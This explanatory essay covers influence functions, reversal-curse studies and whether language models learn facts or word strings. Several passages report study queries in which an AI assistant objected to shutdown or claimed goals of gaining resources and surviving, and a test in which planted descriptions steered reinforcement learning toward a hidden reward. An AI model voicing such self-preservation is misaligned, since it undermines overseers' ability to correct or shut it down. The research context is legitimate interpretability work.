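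## What influence scores can and cannot show about a reversed document

Grosse and colleagues estimated the effect of training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" without actually training a model on it, so the order effect could come partly from the method. How likely that is depends on what the estimate approximates and how well influence scores have predicted the results of real training.

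### A small step away from the finished model

The classical influence function assumes that training has reached the one set of parameters with the lowest possible loss. This assumption fails for large language models because many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting.

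Grosse and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks. In 2022 Bae and colleagues traced most of the error to these two problems. They proposed that the formula approximates something else, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which gives the parameters θ that minimise

(average of D over the training data) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

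Here θˢ stands for the parameters of the finished model, whether or not training had converged, and ε is the small weight on the extra document z. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how much the new model's predictions on a training document differ from the finished model's. For a language model it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every next token the same probability. The last term penalises any change in the parameters, and λ is the damping constant from the influence formula.

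The formula follows in two steps. Let d = θ − θˢ be the movement. When d is small, the average of D is about ½dᵀGd, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the loss on the extra document changes by about ∇L · d. Minimising ½dᵀGd + ε∇L · d + (λ/2)‖d‖² then gives

d = −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

The parameter shift in the influence formula estimates a small move from a finished model that is held close to its old predictions. The correct next tokens in the other documents drop out of D, so those documents only keep the model's predictions where they were. In a real training run, the model would keep learning from them while it learned from the new document.

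An influence score can miss the benefit of a flipped sentence when that benefit depends on two weights changing together. Suppose a model's score for the reverse answer is the product u · v of two weights. Training on the flipped sentence raises u, and training on other facts stated in both orders raises v. If both weights are zero in the finished model, the gradient of the product is also zero, so these weights contribute nothing to the flipped sentence's influence score. Yet if further training raised both weights to 2, the model's score for the reverse answer would be 4. If pretraining had already raised v, the influence score would reflect the benefit of raising u.

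In 2023, Grosse and colleagues wrote that they expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a model's representations. They added that models might learn to generalise across word orders through such nonlinear processes. Later experiments on invented families make this concern more serious, because the ability to complete an inverse relation for new people appeared abruptly as the training data grew. A small step from a finished model would not predict that type of change.

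### Choices that could affect the order result

The 2023 scores cover only the feed-forward layers and treat the attention and embedding parameters as fixed. Grosse and colleagues justify this by noting that most of a transformer's parameters are in the feed-forward layers, but they accept that it probably misses some influence. The omission could matter for word order because attention moves information between words, and some models use the same embedding matrix to read a word and to produce it. If a flipped sentence helped through those parameters, the scores would not include that help.

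They also scored pretrained models, not the assistants that developers build from them. They interpret the scores as showing which documents made a response one the model could give, before fine-tuning made some responses more likely than others.

The curvature matrix G treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, and EK-FAC also treats each layer as independent of the rest. The score is therefore a sum over layers, in which each layer's part of the document gradient is combined only with the same layer's part of the query gradient. If learning a name in the lower layers also changed the upper layers, EK-FAC would leave out that change. This limitation matters because the study's own explanation of the order effect places the name and the office in different layers.

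There is some evidence that the approximations are good enough for their stated target, the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC scores with the PBRF computed by optimisation, using small image and regression datasets and five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, a much slower standard method, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. None of the five queries tested word order, and for the language model the researchers could only approximate the PBRF. They also say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training they ultimately want to understand.

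### How well the scores predict real training

The most negative results come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, which undid the models' safety training. They then took harmful replies from the fine-tuned models and checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first. The table gives the results for Llama 2.

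| Harmful and harmless examples | Three gradient-based methods | Similarity of internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 60 | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 230 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

The gradient-based methods did worse than random picking, which would have been right 8% of the time with 230 harmless examples. On simple arithmetic problems, however, they matched the test question to training examples of the same type 98–99% of the time.

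Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself. They object to the definition because fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although the harmful data raised the rate of harmful replies by 90.71 percentage points and the harmless data by 0.24. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient and so depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length.

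Their test also differs from the Astrobia test. They fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, did not include EK-FAC, and mostly assumed that the influential examples are the ones a person would expect to matter. Even without that assumption, on two of three datasets, models trained on examples selected by the gradient-based methods did worse than models trained on examples selected by similarity of representations.

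Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and checked its predictions by retraining. They fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters and scored each training example by its influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They then took 2.5% of the data from one end of the ranking and either doubled its weight or deleted it. Neither change reliably did better than the unmodified training run, and some moved abstention in the wrong direction. They also tried other weights and found no consistent relation between the weight and the effect.

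When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses in the same examples to encourage or discourage abstention, the effects were much larger and more consistent than those of reweighting, and larger than when they rewrote random examples. So the scores identified examples where changing the content mattered, but failed to predict the effect of changing their weight. That failure is a serious concern for the Astrobia scores, which predict the effect of adding a sentence. But abstention is a broad behaviour that many examples affect, and the effect of a few sentences on the probability of one name should be easier to predict.

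Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well three influence methods recover relevant training sentences in small models trained from scratch, by checking the ten highest-ranked sentences for each query. When the query depended on a grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the figure reached only 30%, whereas BM25, a keyword search, scored 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the sentences mentioned both entities in one corpus and 26% in the other. K-FAC, a relative of EK-FAC, gave the most consistent results of the three methods.

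Some of the disagreement between studies may arise because they define "influence" differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), led by the same two researchers as the 2024 test, used a simple image classifier for which influence could be computed accurately. Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. Rankings based on the shift predicted by the inverse curvature matrix were almost unrelated to those based on a single training step. The rankings also differed depending on whether the query was scored by its loss or by the raw output for the correct class. The classifier is far simpler than a language model, but the result means that two correct measurements of influence can disagree about the same document.

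### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

When someone asks where a model learned a fact, they usually want a document that states it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured how often such documents are also the influential ones. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and gave it 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each prompt, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences by several methods, including their own influence estimator, TrackStar.

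They evaluated each ranking in two ways. First, they scored the position of the highest-ranked sentence that states the fact, giving 1 for first place, one half for second and so on, and averaged the scores over prompts. Second, they trained the finished model for one step on a highly ranked sentence and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Sentences chosen by | Rank score for stating the fact | Average change in the answer's probability |
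|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Gecko (similarity of text embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| Annotations: sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% |

Sentences that stated the fact raised the answer's probability by little more than half as much as the sentences TrackStar retrieved. The gap was wider in the model's training corpus of 365 million passages, where passages retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability by 2.11% and those retrieved by BM25 raised it by 0.83%. Even so, TrackStar's top ten included a passage stating the fact for 51.5% of the prompts.

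Many of the influential passages made the answer more likely without stating the fact. For a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. In the training corpus, 62% of the highest-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer's name. The bare name "Zorald Pfaff" had the same effect in the Astrobia test, but these results involve real facts and a different estimator.

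Order probably explains only part of the gap. Wikipedia introductions usually name their subject first, as the prompts did, so most of the annotated sentences probably matched the prompts' order. Chang and colleagues did not separate the sentences by order. Doing so would test the order effect on thousands of real facts with little extra work. TrackStar's scores would include the attention parameters but not the token embeddings.

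They also suggest that documents stating a common fact can score low because the model learned the fact early and its gradients at the end of training are small. Using invented facts avoids this problem. The gap between the documents that state a fact and those that influence its recall also narrowed in larger models and as training continued. Nobody has reported whether the gap between matched and flipped documents narrows in the same way.

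### How far the fine-tuning experiments answer the worry

The fine-tuning experiments use no influence estimate, so errors in the curvature matrix cannot explain their results. The influence formula's restriction to small steps can hardly explain why GPT-3 failed after hundreds of repetitions of each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained every parameter of their models from scratch, including attention and embeddings, and found the same failure. The order effect is therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of the estimate.

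These experiments mainly support using influence scores to estimate what a finished model would learn from a new sentence about an invented fact, since a small step from the finished model reasonably approximates that learning. The scores are much weaker evidence of which documents taught the model a fact about George Washington, because they are computed at the end of a long training run that began from random parameters. Retraining on invented celebrities doesn't strengthen that evidence.

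The experiments also do not rule out the nonlinear learning described in the 2023 warning, since some of Kim and colleagues' 27 models did learn to reverse. Comparing those models with the ones that failed would test the influence score directly. A flipped sentence about a new family should score well above the bare name only in the models that can reverse. If the scores did not separate the two groups, a low score would be weak evidence about whether a model can reverse a fact. The models are small enough for the scores to be calculated.

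### What a low score means when tracing an answer

A low score for a flipped document supports only the claim that adding one more copy of it to the training set would probably change the probability of this completion after this prompt very little. A score of 1 means that the completion becomes about 2.7 times as likely. In the translation example, the matched document's score of 0.116 corresponds to an increase of about 12%, and the flipped version's 0.030 to about 3%.

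The same document may strongly influence the model's answer to the opposite question, because it presents the facts in the matching order. An investigator who wants to know whether a document taught a model about Pfaff should therefore run at least two queries, one asking for the name and one asking for the office, before ruling the document out.

Low scores for single documents are also weak evidence about the influence of a group. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a document with a score above 1, so they conclude that many documents contributed to each answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for only 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Adding up the scores of a thousand flipped documents gives a rough guess at their joint effect, but the sum leaves out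 any effect that appears only when the model trains on them together, as in the example with u and v. Measuring that effect would require retraining without the whole group.

The same limits apply when the target is a behaviour. One of the 2023 queries was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, and the most influential passage for the largest model was a science-fiction scene with a computer named Hal. That ranking applies only to the exact wording of the reply. A document that describes such behaviour in another order, or contributes to it in response to a different prompt, could score low for this query and high for a similar one.

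Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to unfair payments to the owners of training data, or to the removal of data wrongly classed as irrelevant. Word order could also make payments unfair. If a developer paid publishers according to their influence on questions that ask for a name, a reference book that always puts the name first would earn almost nothing for its facts, even if the model relied on it whenever a user asked who someone was.

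## Does dependence on order mean that learning is tied to surface form?

The influence scores and the failed reversals suggest a broad conclusion, that language models learn sequences of words without learning what the words state. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A learner who grasps "A is B" thereby grasps "B is A".
2. A model that trains on "A is B" does not go on to produce "B is A".
3. So the model has learned the text "A is B" and not the fact.

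The last step relies on the unstated assumptions that a model does not understand a sentence it fails to produce, and that a learner must have learned either the fact or a string of words, with nothing in between.

### Two versions of the complaint

Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse in two ways. The first is as a failure of logical deduction, since "B is A" follows from "A is B" because identity is symmetric. A knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, preserves this symmetry. The models can make the deduction when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the fault seems to lie in how training turns documents into knowledge.

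Berglund and colleagues call this version a simplification, because training teaches a model to predict what people would write, which can differ from what is true. A model could in principle have inferred the reversed statement and still not produce it when prompted, so nobody can directly test whether it made the deduction.

Their second version avoids this difficulty. It describes a failure of meta-learning, which means learning from many examples how to learn from the next one. Writers vary their word order, so a fact that appears in one order is also more likely to appear in the other. A good meta-learner would learn this pattern and raise the probability of "B is A" whenever it trained on "A is B".

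This version of the argument is not about truth, so the point about predicting what people write does not answer it. The evidence that the model fails to use is what people write. But the argument's conclusion is also weaker, because a model can miss a regularity that holds across documents and still learn what each document states.

The regularity may also teach models to reverse facts in their context, which is not what Berglund and colleagues expect it to teach. They note that both orders often appear in the same document. In their example, one sentence introduces Tereshkova by name as the first woman to travel to space, and the next puts the description before her name. A model can predict the name in the second sentence by finding it in the first. Such documents give it practice at this kind of reversal but little pressure to store the reversed fact in its weights. This would fit the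 experiments, where models reverse facts in the prompt far better than facts from memory, though Berglund and colleagues do not propose this explanation.

### Must a learner who grasps a fact grasp its reversal?

The first premise covers only valid reversals. Exchanging the two sides of any other sentence risks what Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal.

It is easy to reverse a statement incorrectly. In the reversal paper, Berglund and colleagues suggest other relations to test in future, and they pair "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y", which does not follow. Rain implies a wet street, but a dry day does not imply a dry street, because someone may have washed it. The valid counterpart is "Not Y implies not X". Another of their pairs, "The cup is on the table" and "The table is under the cup", is sound, but a learner can get from one to the other only if it knows how "under" relates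 to "on", so understanding a sentence is not always enough to reverse it.

A valid reversal may also serve a different purpose in conversation. A speaker might say "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" to explain who Tereshkova was, and reverse the sentence to answer someone who wants to know which woman went first. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that reversals in natural language can differ in this way, so they tested only whether a model links a fact and its reversal more closely than it links unrelated facts, not whether it represents the two orders identically. They found little sign of a closer link.

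The premise also includes a claim about people. Berglund and colleagues open their paper by stating that a human who learns the Tereshkova fact can answer the reversed question, a generalisation they describe as so basic that it seems trivial. This is very plausible, but they did not test people on their invented celebrities, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-3's 0%.

### Backward recall in people and other primates

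People show order effects in memory. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which participants found backward recall harder than forward recall. They report that in one of these, by Li and Lewandowsky in 1995, changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Li and Lewandowsky argued that the two directions depend on different mechanisms.

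This research weakens the inference from order dependence to a lack of understanding, because it shows that memory can treat the two directions differently even in someone who clearly grasps meaning. Being unable to recite a poem backwards, for example, does not show that a person has failed to understand it.

The comparison with human recall is limited, because a list is unlike a fact. A person who learns the alphabet learns the order of its letters, so reciting it backwards is a new task, whereas reversing a fact only restates it. Some of the human studies also concern working memory, which holds a few items for a short time. Its nearest equivalent in a language model is the prompt, and models reverse facts well when the facts are in the prompt. The effects also differ in size, since people find backward recall harder but the fine-tuned GPT-3 models showed no ability to recall the facts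 in reverse. Berglund and colleagues say that they know of no ordering effect in humans as stark as this, and that the relation between the two effects is unclear.

The evidence from animals bears more directly on the question. Berglund and colleagues, citing van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023), report that primates often fail to generalise from one temporal order to the reverse. The title of that study calls reversible symbolic reference "a potential singularity of the human brain".

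This finding can support either side. If reversal is a special ability that people bring to symbols, a model without it lacks something that people have when they understand words, which favours the argument about surface form. But an animal that learns that one event follows another has learned something about the world with no text to memorise, so learning in one direction is possible without learning a string of words. The primate evidence counts most strongly against the word "thereby" in the first premise, since it suggests that reversal is an additional ability and not part of learning an association.

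### Does a model that fails to produce the reversal lack it?

The reply that models predict what people write is weaker against the actual experiments than it first appears, because the tests put the description in the prompt. People may seldom write "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and a model could reasonably give the whole sentence a low probability. But in the tests it only has to predict how a writer who has already mentioned the composer would continue. Most writers would give the right name, so a model that had inferred the fact and could predict writers well would make that name more likely. Berglund and colleagues found no detectable difference in probability between the correct name and a random one.

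The reply is stronger for statements that people often get wrong than for statements about invented celebrities, about whom there are no popular errors. When an error is popular, the most probable continuation can differ from the true one, and a model might produce the error despite having information that contradicts it.

A better objection is that one kind of question is a narrow test of what a model has learned. Chat models that could not name a celebrity from a description usually picked the right name from a list of four, perhaps by recalling what they had learned about each name. So they had learned something they could apply to an unfamiliar question.

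The premise also applies only to particular training runs. Some of the small models that learned about invented families by ordinary next-token prediction did answer reversed questions. If the argument were sound for the models that failed, it would show that they had not learned the facts, but not that next-token training can teach only text.

### Between a string of words and an order-free fact

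Grosse and colleagues separately changed the wording, meaning and order of the sentences about Astrobia and gleem, which makes these sentences a more direct test of the claim that models learn only text. The table compares the results with what one would expect under the two extreme views.

| Change to the document | Measured influence | If the model learned only a string of words | If the model learned a fact without any order |
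|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning and order | kept | should fall | should stay |
| New meaning, same order | lower | should depend on how many words match | should fall |
| New order, same meaning | lower | should fall | should stay |

Rewordings kept their influence while changes of meaning lowered it, which is hard to explain if the score depends only on matching words. But the flipped sentences lost all the influence that came from the relation, so the model doesn't seem to extract a proposition and discard the order in which it was stated.

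All three rows fit an intermediate reading, in which a model learns to predict the next words from the meaning of what it has read. What it learns can be abstract, because many phrases for the same office lead to the same name. But it works in only one direction, because this training doesn't teach the model to get from the name back to the office.

A person who understands spoken French well may be able to translate it into English but struggle to translate English into French. That person has done more than memorise French sentences, but has not mastered the correspondence between the languages in both directions. The model showed a similar asymmetry, since translation documents with the English first had far more influence on an English-to-Mandarin query than those with the Mandarin first.

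The mechanism that Berglund and colleagues sketch fits the same reading. Training on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would be sensible for the same training step to add information about A to the representation of B. But the step depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether the model will later need to predict A from B, so they call it "myopic". They add that a model might still have learned to store such information symmetrically.

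*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a controlled study of family relations, provides direct support. Its models used an inverse relation word correctly as long as the names kept their order. However, the researchers measured this effect of name order only in models they trained from scratch on text generated from templates. When they continued training a pretrained GPT-2, they tested only whether it could complete a relation stated in the prompt.

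The learning in the Astrobia test was also only partly abstract. The rewordings changed everything except the name, and a sentence without the string "Zorald Pfaff" had almost no influence. The model responded to the meaning of the part it read, but the part it had to produce needed to appear word for word in the training sentence. In the single-sentence fine-tuning study on Phi-3, a much smaller model, influence also followed words more than meaning, perhaps partly because that study scored whole sentences.

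The rewording results contradict the claim that these models learned only the surface of the text. Readers who think a learner grasps a fact only if it can use the fact in both directions can still conclude that the models did not grasp the facts.

### Model size and abstraction

If order dependence came from learning only strings, it should weaken in models that rely less on shared words. Grosse and colleagues compared the training passages that most influenced the same AI assistant replies in models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters, and found a marked difference.

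| What the assistant wrote | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, which would encourage "a race to the bottom" | A comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design a cleaning robot's objectives so that it explores safely |
| A joke answer in which Justin Bieber runs Canada and makes Nickelback the official government band | A post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination | A satire that recasts Brexit as a quarrel between villages on an island |
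| A statement that its goals are to gain resources, survive and defend itself | Text about a Minecraft server, where players gather resources and defend themselves | An essay on machines that would resist being switched off |

The most influential passages for the smaller model share phrases with its reply but have little to do with the subject. For the larger model, they share a theme with the reply but few exact words. For the joke about Canada, the larger model's 50 most influential passages included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence became less sensitive to style, and even to language, as the models grew.

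Yet in the translation test, flipping the documents lowered their influence in models of different sizes. Since reliance on shared words declined with model size and reliance on order remained, the two seem to be separate properties. This is one of the better arguments against treating the reversal curse as proof of surface learning. It would be stronger if Grosse and colleagues had reported how the drop changes with model size, since a smaller drop in larger models would suggest that the two are linked.

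One weakness of the comparison is that the contrast is clearest for open-ended replies, while most of the order tests used simple facts. For factual queries such as the one on the Consumer Price Index, the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information at every model size. For famous quotations, the top 100 all contained nearly identical text at every size, as one should expect when the right answer is an exact sequence of words.

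The other weakness is that the displayed passages were filtered. Grosse and colleagues noticed that passages with nearly all their influence in a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant. They marked these as spurious and usually displayed the highest-scoring passage that passed the filter, though they acknowledged that the discarded ones might reflect real influence. The filter is most likely to remove passages that matter only because they repeat a phrase, so the larger model may rely on shared words more than its displayed passages suggest. Because the filter was applied to both models, it probably does not explain the difference between them.

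A model can also acquire an abstract rule without being large. In the study of invented families, a network with only two layers learned to complete inverse relations for people it had never seen, reaching about 85% accuracy after training on more than 10,000 groups. It scored near 0% when it had to apply inverse relations to facts from its training text. It had learned a general rule but could not recall the particular facts, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that only memorises strings. The researchers suggest that the number of examples of a relation can trigger this change, as can the size of the model. However, their training text consisted almost entirely of such examples, unlike ordinary web text.

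### Where in the network the abstraction appears

When Grosse and colleagues scored passages on a third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers at a time, the middle layers produced the most abstract patterns. The query about the Consumer Price Index showed this, and the reply in which the assistant described its goals gave a similar result. For that reply, the upper layers favoured a management text about organisations that "survive and thrive", a phrase from the reply. The lower layers favoured a passage about fake video that happens to contain the word "superintelligent". The middle layers favoured an essay that argues that a machine with any purpose would want to preserve itself.

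The layers that carried the most influence also depended on the type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers, near the words the model was about to produce, for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation.

Translation also shows a strong order effect, even though it depends mostly on the middle layers. If order mattered only in the layers closest to particular words, translation should be less sensitive to it. This suggests that one-way learning extends to the abstract middle layers. The evidence is not conclusive, because Grosse and colleagues did not report how much influence each layer loses when a document is flipped, and the upper layers might account for much of the loss.

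*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* looked for the rule about inverse relations inside 12-layer models. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of" and used the activity at each layer to measure how highly that layer ranked the correct next token. In models that had learned the rule, the correct token's rank began to rise sharply at about layer 5 and was close to first by the last layer. In a model that had trained on only 2,000 groups and had not learned the rule, the correct token ranked low until layer 8, and its average probability peaked at only about 15% before falling in the last two layers.

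They conclude that the relevant mechanism forms in the middle of the network and the later layers mainly convert its output into words. The evidence is correlational, since they did not alter the middle layers to see whether the ability disappeared. But it agrees with the influence results from a much larger model trained on ordinary text. Both models learned something more general than a sequence of words, but neither became able to recall a fact in both directions.

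### Documents that describe a behaviour

The order tests described so far used facts, translations and short instructions. Documents describing how a person or machine behaves would be an interesting case to test, because acting on a description requires more than repeating it. A short search found no experiment that varied the order of information in documents describing a behaviour or character trait.

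The most closely related study is *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team that named the reversal curse. It tested whether a model would act on a description that appeared only in its training data. The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. Pangolin replies in German, for instance, and Albatross answers every question incorrectly. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, they gave it a chatbot's name and a question, without mentioning the habit, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would.

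Training on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot had almost no effect. The largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 different rewordings instead, accuracy rose to 17%. The model had learned the repeated sentence as little more than a string of words, and varied wording let it use some of the description.

The experiment can't show whether order mattered, because the rewordings changed the order as well as the wording. "The Pangolin AI replies in German" puts the name before the habit, as the test does. One of the rewordings, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", puts the habit first. The paper does not report separate results for each order, so the gain could come from varied wording, a larger share of sentences in the test's order, or both.

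In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only by its maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine a document linking Latent to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German, and the second document shared no keywords with the prompt. The best model scored only 9% across all the tasks, but for one prompt GPT-3 models answered most questions correctly in German. We would not expect this from a model that had learned only strings of words.

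Berglund and colleagues also tested the effect of these descriptions on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a numerical reward. They asked the seven-billion-parameter Llama for film reviews, and gave a small reward for positive reviews and one ten times as large for replies in German. After 500 training steps, a model that had trained on the Pangolin documents replied in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same data without those documents never found the larger reward. The two models' training data differed by less than 10%, so a few descriptions changed what the model did in a new situation.

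The team first noticed the reversal problem during this project. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict Smith's name when given the office. They suggested shuffling the order of items in the training text, much as engineers add mirrored copies of pictures when training image models, but they did not try this on the chatbot descriptions.

A small change to their design would test the effect of order. One copy of a model would train only on sentences that name the chatbot before its habit, and another only on sentences that put the habit first, with equal numbers of rewordings. Both would then answer questions as the chatbot. The failed answer-first instructions suggest that the second copy would do badly, but they are an imperfect guide because each called for a fixed reply, while answering any question in German uses a skill the model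 already has.

Influence scores could address the same question in pretraining. Grosse and colleagues traced the assistant's replies about survival and power mainly to science fiction and to articles about the risks of AI. They found no nearly identical sentences in the training data and concluded that the model imitates at a high level of abstraction. In some of the stories, the threat of being switched off comes before the machine's plea to continue, as it does in the query. Moving the plea ahead of the threat and scoring the passages again would show whether a described behaviour depends on order as a stated fact does.
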